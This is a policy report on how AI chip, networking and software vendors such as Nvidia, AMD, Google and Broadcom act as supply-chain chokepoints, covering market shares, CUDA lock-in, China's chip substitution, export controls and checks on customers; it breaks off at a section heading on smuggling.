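# How AI Chip, Networking and Software Vendors Can Be Used to Secure AI Development

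## What AI infrastructure consists of and what makes a supplier a gatekeeper

AI infrastructure is the hardware and low-level software on which companies train AI models and run them for users. Its main component is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). A large training run takes tens of thousands of accelerators working together, so the infrastructure also includes the servers that hold the chips, the network that connects them, the software that controls them and the data centre that supplies power and cooling. A few vendors design and sell most of the specialised equipment and software. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* estimates that Nvidia, the largest vendor, has over 80 per cent of the market for AI GPUs. AMD is its most direct rival.

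Anyone who wants to build advanced AI must buy from a vendor or rent from somebody who did. Governments and researchers therefore see vendors as possible gatekeepers who could help to secure AI development, which here means keeping chips from users barred by a government, protecting models from theft, and making the use of chips checkable. Theft matters because a training run produces a set of numbers, the model weights, and whoever copies them has the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) warns that hackers or insiders could take the weights of a model that its developer never released, and that a single copy runs on relatively little hardware. Checking the use of chips matters for rules such as the EU's AI Act, which imposes extra duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. *Hardware-Level Governance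 of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the US nor the UK had an independent technical way to verify the figures that developers report.

Governments use export controls to keep chips from barred users. A US export control restricts sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or passing them on once they are there, without a government licence. Whether a licence is needed depends on the item's technical characteristics, the destination, the end user and the end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces these rules, and it regulates chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* examines that statute.

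### The vendors' place in the supply chain

A supplier is "upstream" of its customers, who are "downstream" of it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats the industry as a network of organisations linked by the supply of chips, data, models and computing power. Nvidia is in the middle of this network. It designs and sells chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, printing the circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Nvidia's suppliers also hold strong positions, but they do not sell finished accelerators to AI developers, so measures aimed at a particular user or chip fall mainly to the vendors and the companies downstream of them.

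Downstream, system makers such as Supermicro and Dell build accelerators into servers and racks. They sell to operators: AI companies with their own data centres, large cloud companies such as Microsoft, and "neoclouds", whose main business is renting out accelerators. Some companies fill several of these roles. Google and Amazon, for example, design their own accelerators and have mostly offered them through their own clouds, an arrangement in which the designer keeps possession of the chips.

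### One training job, layer by layer

A training job begins as a program, usually written with a framework such as PyTorch. PyTorch is open source, which means anyone may copy and change it, so no vendor can take it away from a customer.

The program passes its heavy arithmetic to libraries, which are collections of ready-made routines tuned to one vendor's chips. Nvidia's include cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and cuDNN for neural networks. These libraries run on a programming platform, in Nvidia's case CUDA, which the OECD describes as in essence the industry standard. AMD's equivalent is ROCm, which has its own libraries. According to *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), AMD makes switching to its chips easy by keeping "cuda" as the device name in PyTorch and using a translation layer called HIP to redirect the work to AMD's hardware. On El Capitan, a supercomputer built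 with AMD chips, PyTorch's test for the presence of CUDA returns "true". AMD therefore offers a substitute for CUDA, but had to fit it to what programmers were used to from Nvidia's platform. After a sale, the vendor still decides which chips each new release of its platform supports and on what licence terms customers may use it.

CUDA in turn relies on the driver, the software through which the server's main processor operates the accelerator. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, traced a job through Nvidia's driver, which has two parts. A closed-source part translates each CUDA request into hardware commands, and an open part, whose code Nvidia published in 2022, handles operations that need the operating system's privileges, such as mapping memory. To submit work, the closed part writes a batch of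 commands into memory, adds the batch's address and length to a queue, and then writes a number to a "doorbell" register on the GPU. The GPU reads the queue, fetches the commands and distributes them to the circuits that compute or copy data. To see those commands, Yan and colleagues had to modify the open part so that it paused the job at every write to the doorbell. An ordinary customer therefore runs vendor code on every job with little idea of exactly what it does, and Nvidia can change that code for any customer who installs a new release.

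A small processor on the accelerator runs firmware, the software stored on a device that starts and controls it. In Nvidia's GPUs, this processor initialises the chip, manages its resources and sets its configuration, according to *GPUBreach* (2026). Vendors normally sign firmware with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before running it. The chip's owner can decline a new version but cannot write one that the chip will accept, so the vendor has control over firmware that it lacks over the layers above. The vendor cannot alter the chip's circuits once the chip has left the factory.

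Training a large model takes many accelerators, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink carry this traffic within a server or rack. Beyond the rack, switches and network cards from Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Arista and others join thousands of servers into one cluster. A training job slows down or stops when these connections do. Network equipment also runs on firmware and operating software that its supplier maintains.

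The operator runs all of this and decides who may log in, which jobs run and whether to install the vendor's updates. Cloud operators also know a good deal about their customers' work because, as Ansari notes, they already record chip-hours, accelerator types, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. A vendor that has sold its chips outright has no such records unless the operator shares them.

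### Seeing what passes, and cutting users off

The theory behind the word "gatekeeper" comes from the study of finance and the internet. Farrell and Newman (2019), two political scientists, observed that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Newcomers join where most others already are, a service gains value with each user, and leaving eventually becomes hard for any one member. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with power over a hub can turn it against others, which Farrell and Newman call "weaponized interdependence". In the "panopticon effect", the state gathers information from what passes through the hub. In the "chokepoint effect", it limits or penalises others' use of the hub.

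Farrell and Newman's clearest case is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could obtain information from SWIFT and have it cut off banks. The United States could also make internet companies hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them exclude other states. Farrell and Newman conclude that a state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and suitable laws and agencies at home. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia and AMD because both are American companies, and export-control law gives it a way to stop a sale.

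Farrell and Newman wrote about states. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence more broadly, as a condition in which "an actor" exploits its position in a network for bargaining advantage. A company can be such an actor. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) distinguishes the power of governments, which restrict exports or impose sanctions, from that of companies, which decide how to allocate their output, which licence terms to set and which customers to support.

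A supplier with a large market share is not necessarily a chokepoint, because customers may be able to buy elsewhere. The same work counts the cost of switching as part of a supplier's power, since a customer who replaces one vendor's chips may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a chokepoint threatens downstream buyers more with losing an input than with paying more for it, because the input is usually a small part of the final cost. This reasoning fits refined minerals better than accelerators, which are among an AI company's largest expenses. It still applies to accelerators in one respect, because a developer can pay more for chips but cannot train a model without them. Vendors are vulnerable too, since Nvidia could not deliver chips if TSMC stopped making them, and TSMC depends on foreign machines, materials and customers.

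Payment instructions pass through SWIFT every day, so whoever controls SWIFT can watch or exclude a bank at any time. A chip vendor, by contrast, handles each accelerator only once, so its power to refuse a customer is greatest at the sale and much smaller afterwards. The vendor also sees little of how a customer uses a chip unless the chip or its operator keeps reporting back.

### Why computing power is thought governable

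Chips attract attention because they are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with data, algorithms and skilled people, and with the finished model. Using their own judgement, they rate each on how easily an outsider can detect it, whether its holder can keep others from using it, how well it can be measured, and how concentrated its supply is.

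| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large clusters are detectable because of their size and power use. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. But an operator might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a developer might one day spread a training run over many smaller sites. Even when a data centre's location is known, satellite images do not reveal which models run inside.

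Computing power is excludable because a chip is a physical object with finite capacity, and nobody else can use the capacity that one user occupies. Data and algorithms lack this property, since anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Whoever possesses a chip can exclude others from using it by controlling its network connection or simply unplugging it. A vendor that sells a chip gives most of this power to the buyer, and much of the technical work on securing AI aims to keep or recover some of it.

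Unlike talent, chips can be quantified, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. But these figures measure capacity, which is only a rough guide to danger. Sastry and colleagues caution that the computing power used to train a model is an imperfect proxy for what it can do, and that a small specialised model may pose a serious risk with very little computing power.

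### Four kinds of leverage

A vendor can influence AI development through whom it sells to, what it signs and updates, what it can observe, and what it designs into its products.

Choosing customers is the oldest of these and needs no new technology. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that companies can allocate scarce capacity or decline to serve particular customers and countries. These decisions matter more when chips are scarce. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. The law also requires vendors to make some of these choices, because BIS requires exporters to determine whether a shipment needs a licence. But refusing one customer does not stop another buyer from reselling chips. Ansari points out that export controls assume somebody can verify the end user after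 the sale and detect diversion (the movement of lawfully sold chips to unauthorised users or countries), but provide no means of doing either.

Signing and updating software give the vendor a continuing but limited role. According to Nvidia's *Why CUDA Compatibility*, a new driver runs programs built with older CUDA tools, but an old driver needs an additional compatibility package to run programs built with a later major version. An owner who stops installing updates can therefore keep running existing programs, though new software becomes harder to use and security flaws stay unpatched. A vendor can let a customer's machines fall behind by withholding updates, but it cannot switch them off that way.

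Customers largely determine what a vendor can observe. Nvidia offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which it described before its release as "opt-in, customer-installed". A program on each server sends data on use, power, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud service but cannot change the server's settings. The service can also check that a GPU is genuine and that its firmware matches Nvidia's reference values, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older Hopper chips. This is useful to operators that want to know the state of their own machines, but smugglers have no reason to enrol.

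Design is the only form of leverage that a vendor must use before the sale. It determines how fast a chip computes, how quickly it communicates with other chips, and which keys and security circuits it contains. For example, Nvidia made the H20 specifically for Chinese data centres so that it would comply with US export controls, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*. Nvidia rejects some other uses of design. In August 2025, it wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs do not and should not have a means of disabling them remotely. Vendors release new accelerators every one or two years, and a new circuit reaches only the chips made after its introduction. For chips already in data centres, a vendor is limited to the circuits they contain and the firmware their owners are willing to install.

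## Why a few vendors hold this position and how long it may last

Nvidia's market share depends on which chips are counted. The estimate of over 80 per cent covers only GPUs and leaves out the accelerators that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts all accelerators from the five largest designers. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold about half of the roughly 20 million chips shipped by late 2025. Because Nvidia's chips are more powerful than average, they made up over 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

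Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents". It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure uses only a chip's rated speed and leaves out memory, networking and software, any of which can make the chip run much slower in practice.

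Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the capacity that each designer shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share of the five | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | Cloud companies, AI developers, governments |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | Google, its cloud customers and, more recently, outside buyers |
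| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | Cloud companies, AI developers, governments |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | Amazon and its cloud customers |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | Buyers in China |

By the same figures, Nvidia shipped 93 per cent of the combined capacity that it and AMD sold. This share is more relevant to a company that wants to buy GPUs to install in its own building.

Nvidia's share would be larger if measured by revenue instead of computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that about three quarters of the price of an Nvidia GPU is gross margin. It values Google's TPUs at what Google pays Broadcom, the American company that turns Google's design into a finished chip and orders it from TSMC. A dollar spent on TPUs therefore buys more silicon than a dollar spent on Nvidia GPUs, so revenue share reflects Nvidia's pricing more than how much computing its rivals could supply.

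Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei to produce 1.5 million, worth 880,000. Huawei would then make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity. Google is much closer to Nvidia in capacity. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, worth 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the capacity of the quarter before. That is about a third of Nvidia's average quarterly capacity for the year, the same ratio as at the end of 2025, so Google has kept pace with Nvidia's growth without clearly gaining on it.

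Supply is even more concentrated further up the chain. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators use its technology, according to the OECD. SK Hynix has over half of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Customers of that size can bargain with Nvidia, and most of them can afford to design their own chips.

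### What it takes to move a program off CUDA

A developer moving a training program from Nvidia's chips to AMD's can leave much of it nearly unchanged, because PyTorch already has AMD versions of the standard operations. Custom kernels are harder to move. A kernel is a small program that runs on the accelerator, and developers write their own when a library routine is missing or too slow. AMD offers a tool that converts kernels from CUDA to HIP, and the conversion is largely mechanical because HIP copies most of CUDA's commands under new names. But the tool cannot convert passages written in Nvidia's low-level instruction language or calls to libraries that only Nvidia offers, so an engineer has to rewrite those by hand.

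A converted kernel may give the right answer and still be slow. To multiply large matrices quickly, a programmer cuts them into tiles that fit the chip's small, fast internal memory, and times the loading of each tile so that the arithmetic circuits are never idle. The best tile size depends on the chip. Nvidia's GPUs execute threads in groups of 32 and AMD's data-centre GPUs in groups of 64, and their internal memories differ in size, so engineers must retune each important kernel. The gains are large. Epoch AI notes that the choice of software for running a model can change its speed more than tenfold, even on identical hardware.

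The developer must then rearrange the work across the cluster. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it and place the parts that communicate most on chips that share the fastest links. If the new rack links a different number of chips, they have to split the model differently. AMD also has its own library for exchanging data between chips, with its own bugs and settings.

Testing takes the longest. Chips round the result of every calculation, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, so the old and new versions never agree exactly. Engineers have to work out whether a difference is harmless rounding or a mistake. They usually train a small model on both kinds of chip and compare the error over thousands of steps. They then repeat the test on larger clusters, because some faults appear only when thousands of chips run together for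 days.

The software for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips differs more from CUDA than AMD's does. Each relies on a compiler that translates the whole program for the chip, and developers must rewrite custom kernels in another language. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has some of the best low-level programmers in the industry, so its failure suggests that the platform was mainly at fault.

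Most of the work of porting software from CUDA to another chip costs about the same whether the developer owns a thousand chips or a million. Suppose porting costs $100 million and the new chips do the same work for 10 per cent less money. The move then pays for itself once the developer spends more than $1 billion on hardware. A leading laboratory easily spends that much, but a university or a typical start-up does not. Small customers therefore find it much harder to leave CUDA than large ones do.

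Published research gives a rough view of which chips smaller users run. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the papers that mention each kind of accelerator. Mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213, but Nvidia still dominates. The count underrepresents the largest laboratories because they publish little about the hardware they use.

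Nvidia also learns from its customers. Leading laboratories push its chips to their limits and expose slow kernels and compiler bugs, which Nvidia fixes for everyone and considers when designing its next chips. A rival with few demanding users finds faults in its own products more slowly.

### Links, racks and the queue for chips

Nvidia sells most of the network as well as the chips. Its main rack for the Blackwell generation, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs joined by NVLink cables and switch chips called NVSwitch. According to Epoch AI, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in the rack, and all 72 can do so at once without slowing each other down. Traffic leaving the rack is limited to 100 gigabytes per second per chip, so engineers keep the heaviest communication inside the rack. A program arranged around 72 closely linked GPUs therefore runs poorly on a system that links only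 eight.

Customers can connect racks with either InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand is a type of network developed for supercomputers, with very short delays. Mellanox was its leading supplier when Nvidia bought the company for about $7 billion in 2020. Ethernet is the ordinary standard for data centres, and many companies make equipment for it. Morgan (2026) writes in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* that many supercomputing laboratories may still prefer InfiniBand but that Ethernet is growing along with AI computing. Nvidia sells Ethernet switches too, so a customer who moves from InfiniBand to Ethernet may still buy from Nvidia.

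Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox has paid off. Its networking revenue was about $3.7 billion in the year to January 2023 and about $20 billion in the nine months to October 2025, calculated by subtracting computing revenue from total data-centre revenue in Epoch AI's figures. Some of the growth comes from NVLink, which is included in every NVL72.

Broadcom is Nvidia's strongest rival in networking, since it makes the switch chips inside many other companies' Ethernet equipment. In 2024, it joined AMD, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others in founding UALink, an open standard meant to link any company's accelerators the way NVLink links Nvidia's. The version published in April 2025 can link up to 1,024 accelerators. Broadcom has since promoted its own Ethernet-based method for the same purpose, so NVLink's challengers are divided. An open standard also can't compete until a company makes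 fast, reliable switches for it, while Nvidia designs its switch and GPU together and ships both at once.

Huawei links many more chips at high speed than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips over optical cables at full speed, and Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 by the end of 2026. At that size, Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so distant chips share links that can become congested. Epoch AI points out that Huawei does not publish the figures needed to judge how much this matters. Still, weak chips with good links can do a lot of useful work, and Huawei does not depend on Nvidia or Broadcom for those links.

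The rack design also adds to dependence on Nvidia. In earlier generations, Nvidia supplied the GPUs and a reference design, which is a tested plan for building a server. System makers followed it and added a main processor from Intel or AMD. Servers that Nvidia assembled itself brought in only about 20 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2023. An NVL72 rack contains Nvidia's main processors as well as its GPUs, links and switches. System makers still assemble many of these racks, but they choose fewer of the components. A data centre built for the racks' weight, liquid cooling and power supply would need alterations before it could take another vendor's racks.

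The chip shortage also keeps customers with Nvidia. A developer that has ported all its code must still find a rival with chips to sell, and Nvidia's rivals depend on the same factories it does. Epoch AI assumes in its model that Nvidia takes 52 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026. AMD, Google and Amazon have to build their accelerators with what remains, so they cannot increase output quickly even when customers want to leave Nvidia. As long as demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can also choose which buyers to supply first.

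### The largest customers are already buying elsewhere

Google used to reserve its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers. In 2025, the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that Google would sell complete TPU systems to outside companies and that Anthropic would take at least a million chips. Anthropic made a larger commitment in 2026, agreeing to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. In October 2026, OpenAI said that it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that roughly $400 billion of the computing commitments Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing were tied to TPUs.

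Anthropic, a leading developer, also trains models on Amazon's Trainium chips, so it now uses three families of accelerator. This is strong evidence that CUDA does not lock a company of that size into Nvidia's chips. Amazon's case is harder to measure than Google's, and Epoch AI is less confident in its estimates for Trainium than in those for any other designer's chips.

These moves have made Broadcom more important, because several of the companies reducing their dependence on Nvidia now rely on Broadcom. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes rising shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking reached $16.7 billion in its third quarter of 2026, more than triple that of a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI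 chip revenue to double in 2027*. Broadcom also plans, with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, to provide OpenAI and Anthropic with more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

AMD has used its own shares to win large orders. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a token price as the orders went ahead. In effect, AMD is paying OpenAI's switching costs. AMD's sales have grown since then, but so have Nvidia's, and Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, doubts that AMD is taking any of Nvidia's share of AI systems.

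Portable compilers could make switching practical for smaller customers. Triton, which OpenAI released as open source in 2021, lets a programmer write a kernel in a language close to Python, and the compiler chooses many of the low-level details for an Nvidia or AMD chip. PyTorch can generate Triton kernels automatically. The start-up Modular is building a broader substitute for CUDA. A portable kernel usually runs correctly on several kinds of chip, which removes most of the rewriting. Programmers who want a chip's full speed still tune for that chip, and compilers must be updated to use the features that each new Nvidia generation adds.

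AI-written code is likely to matter more. Coding agents are unusually well suited to writing kernels, because they can check a new kernel's output against the old version's and time how fast it runs. An agent can therefore try thousands of variants without a person judging each one. This saves labour on rewriting and retuning, the two steps that need the most expert work, and it would help a start-up or a Chinese laboratory as much as Google. Agents save less on the final tests across thousands of chips, because each attempt occupies expensive machines for hours or days. They also cannot shorten the wait for memory. If the cost of moving software keeps falling, Nvidia's position will depend increasingly on having the fastest chips and the largest share of scarce parts.

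### How far China has replaced American chips

China is the most important test of whether a country can do without American vendors, because it has the strongest reason to try. The OECD estimates that Nvidia still had 54 per cent of the Chinese accelerator market in 2025 and Huawei 28 per cent. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reported in June that a draft government plan called for a network of data centres in which 80 per cent of the chips would be Chinese. It identified the limited output of Chinese factories as the obstacle.

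In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and used the heat they could remove to estimate how much power the computers could use. Four buildings had dense enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them appeared to be running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to judge which chips would fill the buildings, and estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

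The 90 per cent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. It is wide because nobody outside Huawei has seen the chips, and their number and type are both inferred. Even the top of the range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined, only two were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

Substitution appears to be happening faster for running models than for training them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models but are only beginning to power training runs. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips fits this pattern. It is easier to switch chips for running a model than for training one because the work divides into many small jobs, a fault spoils one answer instead of a month's training, and much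 of the speed depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. Huawei is less far behind in memory speed. Epoch AI calculates that the Ascend 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000, offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, though only about a third as much arithmetic.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a model with a trillion parameters on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is technically plausible. If Meituan's account is right, the software problems that DeepSeek failed to overcome can be solved, and the harder question is how many chips China can make.

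### Whether export controls wear out the chokepoint

Critics of export controls argue that every use of a chokepoint gives its targets a reason to build a way around it. While Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's chips freely, they preferred them, so Huawei had few demanding customers and little incentive to fix its CANN software. Under the controls, those developers began turning to Huawei. Hugging Face suggests that, as Chinese chips spread, the centre of AI development could shift from the United States to China. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei can catch up this decade but accepts part of the critics' argument. Chinese laboratories short of computing power have good reason to optimise for Huawei's Ascend chips, and because many of them publish their models and methods, Huawei can learn from them early. It could then improve its software as Nvidia did.

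Manufacturing limits are the main reason to expect this to be slow. Huawei's partner SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its best process in mass production packs about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's. Memory is an even tighter limit in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects this year, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the total use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the controls of December 2024 or smuggled in afterwards. The stockpile should run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2028.

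Epoch AI also tried assumptions that favour Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply it, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory production expanded enormously, Huawei might make between 12 and 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. These projections rest on company roadmaps and analysts' forecasts of factory capacity, and they may not account for a new chip design or a method that needs less memory. But an error of two or three times would not close the gap.

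The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the stronger claim that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it making less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascend chips, because a hundredfold increase from that level would put Huawei well past Nvidia's present output. It roughly fits Epoch AI's estimate for only the chips with Chinese HBM, which puts Huawei nearly 200 times behind Nvidia in 2026.

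The two sides are partly talking about different layers, software and chip production. The critics are right that controls on finished chips speed up Huawei's software by giving it a protected market. But controls on lithography machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can offer that market. Software can spread to every user once written, while a chip factory needs machines that China cannot yet make. Selling Nvidia's chips to China to keep its developers dependent would slow the growth of CANN. But the Council calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. A government that made these sales to preserve its later influence would have to give up limiting China's computing power in the next few years.

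Other countries cannot yet turn to Huawei either. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips around the world because demand in China exceeded what it could make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). For now, if an American vendor refuses to supply a company in the Gulf or South-East Asia, that company has no Chinese supplier of comparable size to buy from instead.

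### For whom each layer is a chokepoint

The largest developers and cloud companies can pay to move their software off CUDA, and Nvidia is one of several suppliers to them. They could not replace Nvidia within a year, because nobody else has enough chips to sell, but over three or four years they can shift most of their growth to TPUs, Trainium or their own designs. They would still need TSMC, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory and, for many custom chips, Broadcom.

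Smaller companies, universities and most neoclouds are in a weaker position. They cannot design chips, porting costs more than they would save, and their customers expect CUDA. Nvidia therefore remains a chokepoint for them in both hardware and software, and coding agents are most likely to change that. Buyers who accept Ethernet face no chokepoint in networking between racks, and only those who have already chosen Nvidia's GPUs depend on NVLink inside the rack.

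Chinese developers can increasingly run their models on domestic chips, but they remain short of capacity for training. Their tightest constraints are in lithography and memory, which are earlier in the supply chain than Nvidia and AMD and outside their control.

The United States government loses little control when a developer moves from Nvidia to Google, AMD or Amazon, because these companies and Broadcom are all American and subject to the same export law. Such a move does more to weaken a security measure that depends on one vendor's cooperation. A check built only into Nvidia's chips would have covered about half of the accelerators sold by late 2025, and a developer who disliked it could buy from another vendor. Google also has less control over the TPUs it sells to outsiders. While its TPUs stayed in its own data centres, Google could see who used them and cut a user off at any time.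 Once it sells them to another operator, it has to rely, as Nvidia does, on choosing its customers and on whatever its engineers built into the chip.

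## Choosing and checking customers: sales, resellers and clouds

US export law relies on vendors to refuse suspicious orders before delivery, when they have the most power over a chip. Some sales need a licence from BIS because of the chip and the destination. Others need one only if the seller has "knowledge" that the chip is going to a barred user or use. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this is the case, and a court can infer it if the seller deliberately avoided learning the facts. BIS publishes "red flags", such as a buyer that has no business history or will not explain what the goods are for, and expects exporters to resolve them before shipping.

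These duties are easiest to meet when the seller deals directly with the user. Most accelerators change hands several times first.

### From the designer to the end user

Nvidia sells many of its chips to system makers, which it knows well and can audit. It often also knows the final customer for the largest orders, because it has to decide who gets scarce chips first. For smaller orders, it may know little more than how many chips the system maker wants.

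The system maker knows who ordered the servers, where it delivered them and which serial numbers they carry. When it ships a server abroad, it is the exporter and has to check the buyer. But it competes with companies that sell nearly identical machines, so it may lose the order if it spends a long time investigating the buyer. It also has a commercial reason to keep its customer list from Nvidia, which could approach those customers itself.

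Some servers then go to distributors, who resell them, often in small lots. A distributor may collect an end-user statement, a signed form that names the final user and the purpose. If that user resells the servers, nobody further up the chain deals with the new owner.

A cloud company keeps the servers and rents them out. It knows its account holders, but an account holder can rent the capacity to someone else. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, a senator asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the customers of companies that rent out Nvidia's chips. He replied, "Obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

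Sellers at any of these stages can check a buyer's ownership, site, power supply and intended use. Ownership matters because the US requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips are going to another country. A seller can find a declared Chinese parent by reading company registers and asking for a chart of shareholders, but these will not reveal a local person who secretly holds shares for someone else.

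The seller checks a site by sending inspectors to compare the serial numbers on the racks with those on the invoices, but an inspection shows only what is there that day. A broker who called himself William told reporters that a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to see that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts the 2,400 chips in that order as allegedly smuggled. If William's account is true, either the inspectors were looking for faulty installation rather than smuggling, or somebody misled them.

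A buyer's power supply is harder to fake. By Sastry and colleagues' figure for the H100, 10,000 chips draw about 12.5 megawatts before networking and cooling. A buyer that intends to run them needs a building with a grid connection of that size, so a seller can ask for the electricity contract and confirm it with the utility.

Intended use is the hardest of the four to check, because the seller has little evidence beyond the buyer's word. A cloud company can truthfully answer that it will rent the chips to customers without identifying them.

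### How much computing power smugglers have moved to China

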